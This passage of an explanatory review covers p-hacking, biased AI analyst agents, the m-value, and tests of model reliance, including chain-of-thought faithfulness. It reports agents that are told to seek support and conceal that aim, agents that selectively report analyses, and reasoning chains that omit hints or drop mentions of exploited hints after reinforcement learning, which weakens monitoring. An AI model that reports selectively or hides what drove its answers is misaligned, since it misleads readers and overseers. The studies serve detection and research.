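which is 64% for 20 tests and 99.4% for 100. An analyst who wants a result in one particular direction has a 40% chance of finding it in 20 tests. The smallest of the 20 p-values has a median of 0.034, so a reported p-value of 0.03 would be quite ordinary. It would have to be below about 0.0026 to be as rare as a single test's 0.05.

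Analyses of the same records are not independent, because they share most of their cases and variables. A chance pattern that makes one significant will often make others significant too. If all 20 always agreed, the chance of at least one significant result would stay at 5%, as with a single test. Real analyses fall between full agreement and independence. If the test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 42%. With a correlation of 0.9, it is still about 15%. A reader could correct for this if they knew how many analyses the researcher had tried and how closely related they were, but papers rarely include that information.

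P-hacking is searching for an analysis that gives a significant result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites Cornell's Food and Brand Lab, whose findings about eating habits influenced public policy. Investigators found that the lab had often reanalysed its data and reported selectively until significant effects appeared, and journals retracted 18 of its papers.

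The problem can arise without a deliberate search. A researcher may run only one analysis but choose it after looking at the data, and would have chosen another if the data had looked different. The p-value is then too low, even though the researcher never discarded a result. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

### Human teams with the same data

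In a many-analyst study, independent teams answer the same question using the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes one in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. In another project, 73 teams studied immigration and support for the welfare state, and their estimates varied widely.

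The evidence on whether researchers' own beliefs explain such differences is mixed. Bertran and colleagues note that neither project found a strong association between a team's prior belief and its result. But George Borjas and Nate Breznau later compared 42 of the immigration teams by their views. For each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, the average estimated change in welfare support was 2.8 points lower among anti-immigration teams than among pro-immigration ones. Miao and colleagues use this analysis as their human benchmark.

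Human teams rarely record the analyses they discard, and organising dozens of teams can take years. Language-model agents can keep a full record, and an experimenter can change one of their instructions while holding everything else fixed.

### Instructing AI analysts to find support

Bertran and colleagues gave each agent the referee data, data from a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, or data from a long-running American election survey. They specified the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and the agent made all other choices itself. They used two Claude models from Anthropic and two Qwen models from Alibaba, and tested each model with five different sets of instructions, or personas.

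A separate language model audited the full record of each run for errors such as invented results, missing measures of uncertainty or estimates of the wrong quantity. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

| Persona | Main instruction | Runs rejected by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Expect the hypothesis to be false | 21% |
| Standard | No stated expectation | 23% |
| Positive | Expect the hypothesis to be true | 22% |
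| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | Do the same by any means, and keep the aim out of the report | 57% |

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the strong confirmation-seeking persona than with the negative one, by 34 percentage points for the election survey and 66 points for the programming trial. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them.

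The largest gap came from the only randomised experiment of the three. Randomisation deals with confounding, but the agents still had to decide how to handle recorded times of zero, which characteristics to adjust for and how to model differences between programmers. They made different choices on all of these.

The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analyst models, so it may have missed errors that it tends to make itself. Some of the runs it passed may therefore be incorrect.

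### Giving AI analysts an opinion

Miao and colleagues did not ask their agents to find support for a particular conclusion. In the immigration experiment, one persona was a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought immigration undermined support for welfare, and the other held the opposite views. Both prompts ended by asking for a rigorous analysis based on the agent's best statistical judgement.

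Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, and then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. Twenty agents per persona did this for each of four questions. The other three were about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results on all four.

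On immigration, the average gap between the two personas was 2.0 points, or 72% of the gap between the human teams. The agents differed much more in statistical confidence, with an average gap in Z-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) of 5.7, compared with 0.6 among the human teams. A Z-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real relationship with welfare attitudes. The agents' conclusions still differed in the direction of their assigned beliefs, by 0.8 points on average. The dataset covers about 152,000 people, but immigration varies only across about 107 combinations of country and survey year. Shuffling so few values can leave sizeable chance patterns for an agent to find.

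Most of the reports looked sound to reviewers. GPT-5.4 reviewed all 160 and found no major methodological error in 137, or 86%. People with doctoral-level statistical training reviewed a sample of 40, three to a report, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the reports, or 78%. GPT-5.4's pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas.

The human reviewers often disagreed, with an average agreement of only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, much as a reader of a published paper would, and not the 99 alternatives. The review results therefore show how hard it is to detect selection from a finished report, but they are weaker evidence that the reported estimates were sound.

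### Exploration and selection

The agents' records show that their beliefs affected both which analyses they tried (exploration) and which one they reported (selection). In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between them grew over the next nine rounds as they explored in different directions. It widened further when each agent picked its main finding, which was closer to its assigned belief than the average result from the tenth round. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on all four questions.

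For example, two agents found almost the same small negative association between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were confounding the result, so it decided to compare each country with itself over time. Suspected confounding is a good reason to try another analysis, but if agents look for confounders only when they dislike a result, the results they like will get less scrutiny.

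To map the alternatives, Miao and colleagues added a neutral persona and collected more than 6,000 analyses of the immigration data. They kept the 4,392 that passed review and sorted them by estimated effect to produce a specification curve. The estimates ran from clearly negative to clearly positive, and 71% were negative.

The measure of immigration mattered most. Analyses based on the number of immigrants living in a country tended to give negative estimates, while those based on recent arrivals tended to give positive ones. The odds of using recent arrivals were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration ones. The two measures arguably correspond to different questions, so some of the estimates that seem to conflict may not. Readers of a headline about "the effect of immigration" would not see that difference.

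### Why opinions mattered more in one experiment

In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, merely expecting the hypothesis to be true or false had a modest effect on the conclusions. Instructions to search for support caused the large shifts. Yet Miao and colleagues found that beliefs alone were enough to produce opposing conclusions.

The most likely reason is that their procedure required every agent to fit 100 models and choose one, which gave the agent's belief many opportunities to influence the result. The instructions also told each agent to recall its perspective at the start of each round. Bertran and colleagues asked for one complete analysis and required an exhaustive search only from the two confirmation-seeking personas. Their prompt for the positive persona also asked for sound practice and openness about the strength of the evidence. The other experiment found almost no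 gap in its first round, which fits this explanation.

The experiments also differed in what they measured. Bertran and colleagues mainly measured yes-or-no verdicts, and a belief might shift the average estimate without changing many of those. Bertran and colleagues also fixed in advance which quantity to estimate. However, Miao and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with a fixed quantity and still found a gap, so freedom to choose the quantity cannot be the whole explanation. A direct test would vary the amount of required search while keeping the prompts and models the same, but nobody has done this yet.

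Other work also suggests that the form of the request matters. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises an experiment by Samuel Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents analysed four published datasets with little or no effect. The agents' estimates stayed stable even when the prompt openly asked for significant results, but the agents began to search through many analyses when the prompt described this as a way to bound uncertainty.

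Balani and Panda tested how a model reports a finished analysis by giving it fixed summaries of results and varying only the request. When the summary showed a clear effect and the prompt demanded brutal criticism, 29 of 30 reports wrongly cast doubt on the effect, compared with none of 30 under a neutral prompt. Another language model scored the reports, so these rates depend on its judgement. None of the 120 reports on a confounded result got the main conclusion wrong, but the summary already showed that the apparent effect had failed a robustness check. The experiment therefore did not test whether the model could notice a confounder that nobody had pointed out.

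### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a companion to the p-value called the m-value, short for multiverse value. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how the result would vary with new data. The m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how the result would vary with a different acceptable analysis. If t₀ is the reported result and T(A) is the result of an analysis A drawn from the acceptable ones, then

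m = 2 × min{P(T(A) ≤ t₀), P(T(A) ≥ t₀)}.

For example, if 60 of 4,000 acceptable analyses give a result at least as low as the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 60/4,000 = 0.03. The doubling puts it on the same scale as a two-sided p-value. If researchers chose which acceptable analysis to report at random, 5% of their m-values would be below 0.05.

To estimate the m-value, Miao and colleagues use a method they call Agentic Bootstrap:

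1. Create personas for, against and neutral towards the claim.
2. Run many agents with each persona, and record every analysis they try.
3. Remove the analyses that fail review.
4. Count how many of the rest are at least as extreme as the reported result.

A run of 100 analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, and the whole set for the immigration question cost about $100. The middle 95% of Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. The middle 95% of effect estimates covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as a typical analysis's own 95% confidence interval, so such an interval left out most of the uncertainty about this question.

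Miao and colleagues compared these results with 897 analyses by the human immigration teams. Of the human analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random choice. Among statistically significant analyses, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. They consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

The human and agent results could also differ for reasons other than selection. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. The agents' analyses also went through a step that could correct their standard errors, whereas the human results stayed as reported. Understated standard errors make Z-statistics larger, so they could put a human result in the tail without any selection.

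The m-value also depends on who generates the alternatives, because different prompts, personas or reviewers would produce a different set. In one test, a set generated with GPT-5.4 agreed with the original set on 93% of decisions about whether a human result's m-value was below 0.05. This agreement is encouraging, but it may partly reflect two language models favouring the same methods.

### Publishing the alternatives and the prompts

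Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers who use AI analysts publish a specification curve or a similar summary of the alternative analyses, a practice known as multiverse reporting. A reader can then see whether a finding depends on one unusual choice. Thomas and colleagues object that researchers still decide which alternatives to include. Someone who wants a finding to look stable can leave out the analyses that contradict it, so the full log of attempts is more informative than a selection.

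Bertran and colleagues also want researchers to disclose their exact prompts, along with their code and data. Disclosure would expose a prompt that tells an agent to search for support, but readers might see no problem with one that states an opinion and then asks for rigour. Because agents' choices vary from run to run, a researcher could also run a neutral prompt 20 times and report only the most convenient answer. Researchers therefore need to disclose the number of runs as well.

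Researchers can also use AI analysts to find which parts of a published method are too vague. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method from the referee study and let them fill in the missing details. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices made little difference in that case. A wide spread would have shown which details the team should have specified.

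### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration means committing publicly to an analysis plan before collecting the data. It keeps researchers from trying different analyses and picking the one whose result they prefer, because they have no data to try them on yet. This protection disappears when a language model produces the data, for example by labelling thousands of documents. A researcher can try prompts on the model until the labels support the desired conclusion, and then preregister that prompt.

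Thomas and colleagues suggest committing to a future model instead. The researcher chooses the prompt, settings and statistical test using current models, then registers them with precise rules for which new models are eligible. The result that counts comes from the first eligible model released afterwards. In their sample, someone who registered on a random day would have waited an average of about two weeks.

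They tested this on two tasks with no real effect. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-written, when presumably none were. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a person's food diary had fewer calories, using diaries from 100 people. The later day should have fewer about half the time. The researchers counted a "hack" if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

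Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, 73.9% of hacks on the review task and 72.7% on the diary task did not carry over to the next model. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment, in which six of seven hacks failed on the first eligible model, Grok 4.20.

Chance could explain much of the diary result. If the prompts had no effect and a model guessed at random, it would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such hacks would disappear on another try. Models do not guess at random, but the comparison shows how weak the 53% threshold is. Thomas and colleagues calculate that statistical significance would require 59%, and only two of their diary results reached it. The review task includes clearer cases, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelling 13% of the reviews as AI-written when it received them in batches of ten, while the next model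 labelled none with the same prompt.

The commitment is useful even if few hacks fail, because it stops the researcher from searching the new model's answers for a significant result. But it only applies when the model's answers are the data. If a researcher has already searched an existing survey for a significant regression, running the same code with a newer model will produce the same number.

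### A confounder missing from every analysis

These remedies all address the choice among available analyses, so none of them helps if every analysis omits the same confounder. Averaging more analyses, like collecting more records, does not reduce the bias from that omission.

Suppose nobody at the hypothetical hospital had recorded how severe each patient's illness was. Analysts could fit different models, drop unusual patients or split the data by year, and nearly all would find about 9 extra deaths per hundred treated patients, although treatment actually prevents 7.5 deaths per hundred. The specification curve would be almost flat, and the m-value would not indicate a problem. A preregistered analysis would give the same wrong answer.

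The m-value measures how unusual a result is, so it can even count against the right answer when few analysts adjust for the confounder. Suppose severity is in the records, but only two of 100 analysts adjust for it. Their estimate of 7.5 fewer deaths would have an m-value of 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, so it would look suspiciously extreme, while the biased estimates from the other 98 would look typical.

Methodological review may not catch the omission either. Miao and colleagues told their reviewers not to fail an analysis for limitations that any reasonable analysis of the same data would share. This was sensible for comparing analyses, but an unrecorded confounder is one of those limitations. Bertran and colleagues warn that AI analysts may also share blind spots from their training data, so a thousand agents may all overlook a variable that a ward doctor would think of immediately.

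## Testing what a model's output depends on

Researchers can check a trained model for mistakes more directly than they can check an analysis of fixed records, because they can change the model's input or internal workings and rerun it as often as they like.

These tests measure whether changing a feature of the input changes the model's output, not whether changing that feature in the world would change the outcome. Suppose someone changes "asthma" to "no asthma" in a patient's record and runs the pneumonia model again. The predicted risk of death rises, which shows that the model relies on asthma, but this does not mean that curing asthma would endanger the patient. A model also need not rely on a real cause. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, a model that uses blood pressure may predict strokes well without using the record of who took the drug.

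A correlation in the training data doesn't show that a model relies on it. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) give the example of a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. Water in the background correlates with the label, but it is a shortcut only if the model uses it. A test of reliance can't determine whether the reliance is a fault, because that depends on the intended task.

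### Leaving out part of the input

The easiest test is to withhold part of the input and measure how much accuracy remains. The result is called a partial-input baseline. The rule that ignored the X-ray and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate was one example.

In early datasets of questions about pictures, models could answer many questions from the wording alone. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts that researchers published a rebalanced dataset in 2017 and test sets with different typical answers in 2018, but that a 2024 audit still found many such questions in popular benchmarks. *MMGist* (2026) reports that accuracy without images was 66.7% on AI2D, which is about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. A model can answer without the image if the wording reveals the answer or if the language model learned the answer in training.

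*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an extreme case involving 500 questions about parts and wholes. Six models scored 67% to 95% with the photographs and 66% to 95% with a plain grey image in their place.

Researchers also have to allow for guessing. A model that gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right with the image and 50% without it keeps 83% of its accuracy, although a coin would also get 50%. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this with

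ρ = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c),

where a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with the image, and c is the accuracy of random guessing. In the example, ρ is 0. For one small model, the uncorrected ratios were almost the same on two benchmarks, at 0.83 on BLINK and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. The corrected values were 0.27 and 0.66, so the model depended on the image much more in BLINK.

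Repeating the test helps to identify lucky answers. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model that was not shown the image passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but passed only 4 all three times. If the model had a 50% chance of passing each attempt on 77 of the tasks and no chance on the rest, about 67 tasks would have had at least one pass and about 10 would have had three. Luck could therefore explain most of the successes, although one question, about a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, largely contained its own answer.

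A low score without the image can be misleading too. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, on 300 yes-or-no questions. Its accuracy was 94% with the image and 50% without it, when it answered "no" to every question. The 50% may reflect a default response to a missing image rather than a failed attempt to answer from the text. When the researchers blacked out parts of the image instead, accuracy was 88% or 78%, depending on how much they hid.

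The test can also remove the question and keep the image. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) includes such a version of its Polish benchmark, because models can sometimes pick the right option from the answer choices alone.

A high score on partial input shows that a model can pass the benchmark without the ability it is meant to test, but a model given the full input may still use the rest. Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger made this point about natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, in their 2022 paper "Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't". A score near chance on partial input suggests that the missing part matters, but the model may still rely on a shortcut in that part, such as a hospital's marker in an X-ray.

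### Subgroups and new sites

A model that relies on a shortcut can have high average accuracy if the shortcut works in most cases. Suppose a tester sorts the animal photographs into four groups, one for each combination of animal and background. The background-only model is right exactly when the background matches the animal. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, is 0%. The shape-only model is right 75% of the time in every group, so its average and worst-group accuracy are both 75%.

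Real gaps between average and worst-group accuracy can also be large. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The model's accuracy was 92.6% on average but 59.0% in the worst of 16 groups, each of which paired one of the two labels with one of eight identities mentioned in the comments, such as Muslim or LGBTQ.

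When groups are small, the lowest score is low partly by chance. If 16 groups of 50 cases each had a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 70% on average. A real gap shows where a model fails but not why, since the cases in that group may be harder or have less reliable labels. A good worst-group score doesn't rule out failures in groups that nobody defined.

Testing a model on data from another site can expose shortcuts that nobody has thought of, because many features change at once. Whether it exposes a shortcut depends on where the correlation came from. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in data collection. If only the waterbird pictures in a dataset carry a photographer's signature, a model that uses the signature will do worse on pictures from elsewhere. But waterbirds tend to be near water, so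 a model that uses the background may do well at every site.

Good accuracy at a new site therefore supports using the model at similar sites, but does not show that the model uses the intended features. A drop in accuracy is also ambiguous because, as with the pneumonia X-rays, the new site may have different patients or label them differently.

### Changing one feature

A counterfactual edit removes much of this ambiguity. The tester changes one feature of an input x to make x′, keeps everything else the same, and measures the change in the model's output, f(x′) − f(x). In one such edit, testers swapped the left-right markers between two X-rays and used swaps of random patches as the control.

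The edit must also leave the correct answer unchanged, because otherwise even an ideal model would change its output. This makes text hard to edit, and somebody first has to think of a feature worth editing. UNMASK automates both jobs. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). It works in six steps:

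1. **Propose.** A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that should not matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example. From 5,000 examples, this produced 625 candidates.
2. **Clean up.** The program removes duplicates and runs each rule on the examples that inspired it. A second language model checks whether the code matches its description, and the first rewrites faulty rules. After merging rules with similar meanings that matched many of the same examples, the program had 172 left.
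3. **Look for correlations.** On one part of the data, a statistical test checks each rule for an association with a label, with a correction for the number of tests. The association must appear again on a separate part. The program then discards rules that match almost every example with a label, rules that predict the label poorly and rules that overlap, and keeps the ten with the highest combined score.
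4. **Screen the classifier.** The program takes examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. A rule passes if the classifier predicts the associated label more often on these than on examples without the pattern.
5. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The rule confirms that the pattern has gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. GPT-4o tries again, with feedback, if either check fails.
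6. **Measure.** For each accepted edit, the program calculates

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text).

The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the label's probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

### What UNMASK found

Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older models, because earlier work had established which surface features each one uses. All ten patterns passed the screening step in both models. The edits then confirmed that BERT relies on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. The table gives five examples. An odds ratio of 2.9 means that the odds of the label are 2.9 times as high when the pattern is present.

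| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average Δp (points) | Reliance confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both models |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both models |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the first sentence | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both models |
| Absolutes such as "all" and "none" with opposite meanings in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT only |
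| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

Stronger correlations in the data did not lead to larger changes in the output. For three patterns that BERT relied on, RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than 3 points, with intervals that included zero, although both models had trained on the same data. The pattern in the bottom row had the highest odds ratio, but the edits did not show that either model relied on it. The models may still use it, since it appears in only 1% of contradictions and the test may have had too few examples.

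The edits confirmed no reliance in a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Removing words such as "stupid" and "superb", which were strongly associated with the labels, changed the average probability by less than 1 point. This is better explained by the edits preserving each review's sentiment, which other words still expressed, than by Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that the model had learned to ignore these correlations. A model that depended entirely on sentiment words could pass this test as long as it did not need any particular list of them.

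On CivilComments, removing words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67 points. UNMASK lists both as spurious features, but insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so someone still has to judge whether the model should rely on a feature. When a comment contained several of these features, the edits removed them together, so each figure is an upper limit on that feature's own contribution.

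People who checked 100 of the accepted edits found that 94 had kept the correct label. Even a good edit may change other things, such as the length or tone of a sentence. UNMASK also can't find a shortcut that nobody can write as a true-or-false rule, such as a subtle difference in style.

If the output changes after a clean edit, that is strong evidence that the model relies on the edited feature for inputs of that kind. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the model doesn't rely on the feature, because another feature may supply the same information. For example, if both a marker and the image contrast reveal the hospital, removing only the marker may not change the output. A large change can also be hard to see in probabilities near 0% or 100%. A fall in log-odds from 8 to 5 lowers the probability only from 99.97% to 99.3%.

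### Maps of influential pixels

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can use feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. For an image, these scores form a saliency map. The simplest kind shows the gradient ∂S/∂x, which is how fast the model's score S for a label changes with each pixel x.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for saliency maps. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, working down from the top layer. The second trains a copy of the network on shuffled labels. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change in both cases. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, passed. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed because its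 map hardly changed when the weights were random.

The experiments also showed that judging maps by eye can be misleading. In a map made with integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomised several of the model's layers, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original map. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures very similar to some of the maps.

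*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the check's results depend on the images used. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified check in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. Researchers still use the original check, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). If a method passes, its maps depend on the model, but they may not reveal a shortcut.

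Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanation methods can reveal a spurious correlation that the user doesn't already know about. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, then confirmed the reliance by adding the feature to other images and checking that the prediction switched at least 85% of the time. When the tag was in the image and the researchers knew to look for it, saliency maps usually highlighted it, but they also tended to highlight it for normal models that did not use it. For images without the tag, the maps gave little sign that anything was wrong. No method reliably revealed the blur.

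The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. For models with a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. It fell to 2 only when the researchers both warned people about possible shortcuts and showed them scores for named concepts, such as "tag". *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts, and proposed a way to compare different kinds of explanation.

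A highlighted tag is therefore a good reason to edit the tag out and check whether the output changes, but it does not prove that the model relies on the tag. The model may also rely on the tag even when the map highlights only the lungs.

### Activation patching and ablation

Activations are the numbers that a network calculates between its input and its output. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, then reruns it on the first input while replacing a component's activations with those saved from the second. If the output moves towards the second input's output, the difference between the inputs can affect the output through that component. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by replacing its activations with their average.

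Zhao and colleagues used these methods to trace inflated confidence ratings by comparing prompts that contained a wrong answer with prompts that contained the correct one. They replaced the wrong answer with the correct one rather than random words so that both prompts would resemble normal input. Before the model wrote its rating, they subtracted its average score for six low ratings, such as 15, from its average score for six high ones, such as 85. In one of the models, keeping 3,000 of 527,743 connections preserved at least 70% of the difference in this measure between the prompts.

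The high-minus-low score in that model averaged 10.05 on one dataset. Removing each of the ten most important components separately lowered it by amounts that summed to about 20.3, but removing all ten together lowered it by only 8.5. The components overlap, so it would be misleading to use separate ablations to estimate how much each one contributes.

In the other model, some highly ranked components had no effect when Zhao and colleagues removed them alone. They interpret these components as relays that pass information along. But removing a component may also have no effect because another component is enough to produce the same output. In that case, removing both would stop the output.

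Patching can also exaggerate a component's role by creating activations that the model would not normally produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this often happens across a wide range of methods and can activate circuits the model does not otherwise use. Some earlier experiments multiplied a feature's value by up to 15. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a related dispute over whether patching often succeeds through dormant pathways that run parallel to the real one.

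*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags patches that are far from a component's usual activations. It measures the distance as

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where a is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of normal ones. The default warning level is 2. With a single number, this means two standard deviations from the mean. But if a component has 1,000 activations, a typical normal set has a distance of about 32, so the warning level has to depend on how many there are.

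A patching effect shows that a component can change the output when the rest of the model is processing a particular input. To conclude that the model normally works this way, researchers also need evidence from ablation, from several pairs of inputs and from patches that keep activations within their usual range.

### Planted hints

Many language models write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. A chain is faithful if it matches what determined the answer. To test this, researchers add a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", that points to an option the model did not pick without the hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether the chain mentions the hint.

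In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a suggested answer in the prompt could change a model's output without appearing in its explanation. Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, the explanation included the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the hinted runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did.

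The measured rate also depends on which text researchers check and how they classify it. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains, compared with 28.6% of the final answers that users would read. Young also found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

If adding the hint changes the answer but the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the chain of thought has left out something that affected the answer. If it does mention the hint, this shows only that the model can report that kind of influence, and real influences are rarely as conspicuous as a professor's opinion.

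### Deleted and altered reasoning steps

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by deleting steps, inserting mistakes or replacing the text, and checking whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues found that this dependence varied greatly between tasks.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 experiment with open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had "minimal causal impact" on answers to mathematics questions. Removing half the steps barely reduced accuracy. Another group replaced correct reasoning chains with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. These results may not apply to the leading commercial models, and outsiders cannot easily check because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish those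 models' raw chains.

If changing a step in a model's written reasoning changes the answer, the answer depends on that text. If the answer stays the same, the step may play no part in producing it, or another step may provide the same information, as a backup component can in an ablation experiment.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use tests of this kind to argue that leaving out a hint does not make a chain of thought unfaithful. The chain may be accurate but incomplete, since a short text cannot describe everything in a large computation. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the chains failed the hint test. In many settings, replacing those chains with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, with rates of up to 60%.

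To find out whether such chains carried a hint's influence, they combined the original question with a chain that the model had written after seeing the hint. If x is the question, c the original chain and c_h the chain written with the hint, the indirect effect is

E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)],

where p is the probability of the hinted answer. For the professor hint, this was above zero in all three models, even though the chains did not mention the professor. The text was therefore part of how the hint changed the answer. But a chain can do this by making a persuasive case for the hinted option, and its reader would still not learn why the model favoured that option. The language model that checked for mentions was also unreliable, finding only 31% of them. The main results held when the researchers kept only chains with none of the hint's words.

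Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question. With 16 chains, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, which they take as a sign that single chains are often incomplete. But a user normally reads just one chain, and 16 independent chains would reach 89% even if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. Sampling more chains made little difference for less obvious hints, such as black squares beside the suggested answer.

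An incomplete chain can still be useful for monitoring, because a mention of a suspicious influence is much more informative than the lack of one. Suppose a hint affects 30% of answers, and the chain mentions it in 40% of those cases and 1% of the others. A mention raises the probability that the hint affected the answer from 30% to 94%, while the lack of a mention lowers it only to 21%. If the chain mentioned the hint in 90% of the cases where it affected the answer, the lack of a mention would lower the probability to 4%. But training can weaken this evidence. Young notes that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their chains mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

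## Testing whether a claimed effect holds in the world

You can check a causal claim without access to the model that produced it. The checks apply to the claim's assumptions and data, so they work the same way whether the analyst was a person or a language model.

### The question, the graph and the controls

A claim such as "the drug raises deaths" doesn't specify who would take the drug, what they would get otherwise or when deaths would be counted. Writing the claim as an intervention makes the analyst specify all three. For the hypothetical hospital, the analyst might compare P(death within 30 days | do(treat on admission)) with the same probability under do(do not treat). Chou and colleagues ask what the ideal A/B test (a randomised experiment on a product's users) would be, even if nobody could run it. Fixing when treatment would start also separates the variables that came before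 it from those that came after.

The next step is to draw the causal graph. At the hospital, severity has arrows to treatment and to death, the doctor's habits have an arrow to treatment, and treatment has an arrow to death. A back-door path is a route between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment, such as treatment ← severity → death. An open back-door path creates an association even if the treatment does nothing. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, adjusting for a set of variables is enough if

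- none of them is an effect of the treatment, and
- together they block every back-door path.

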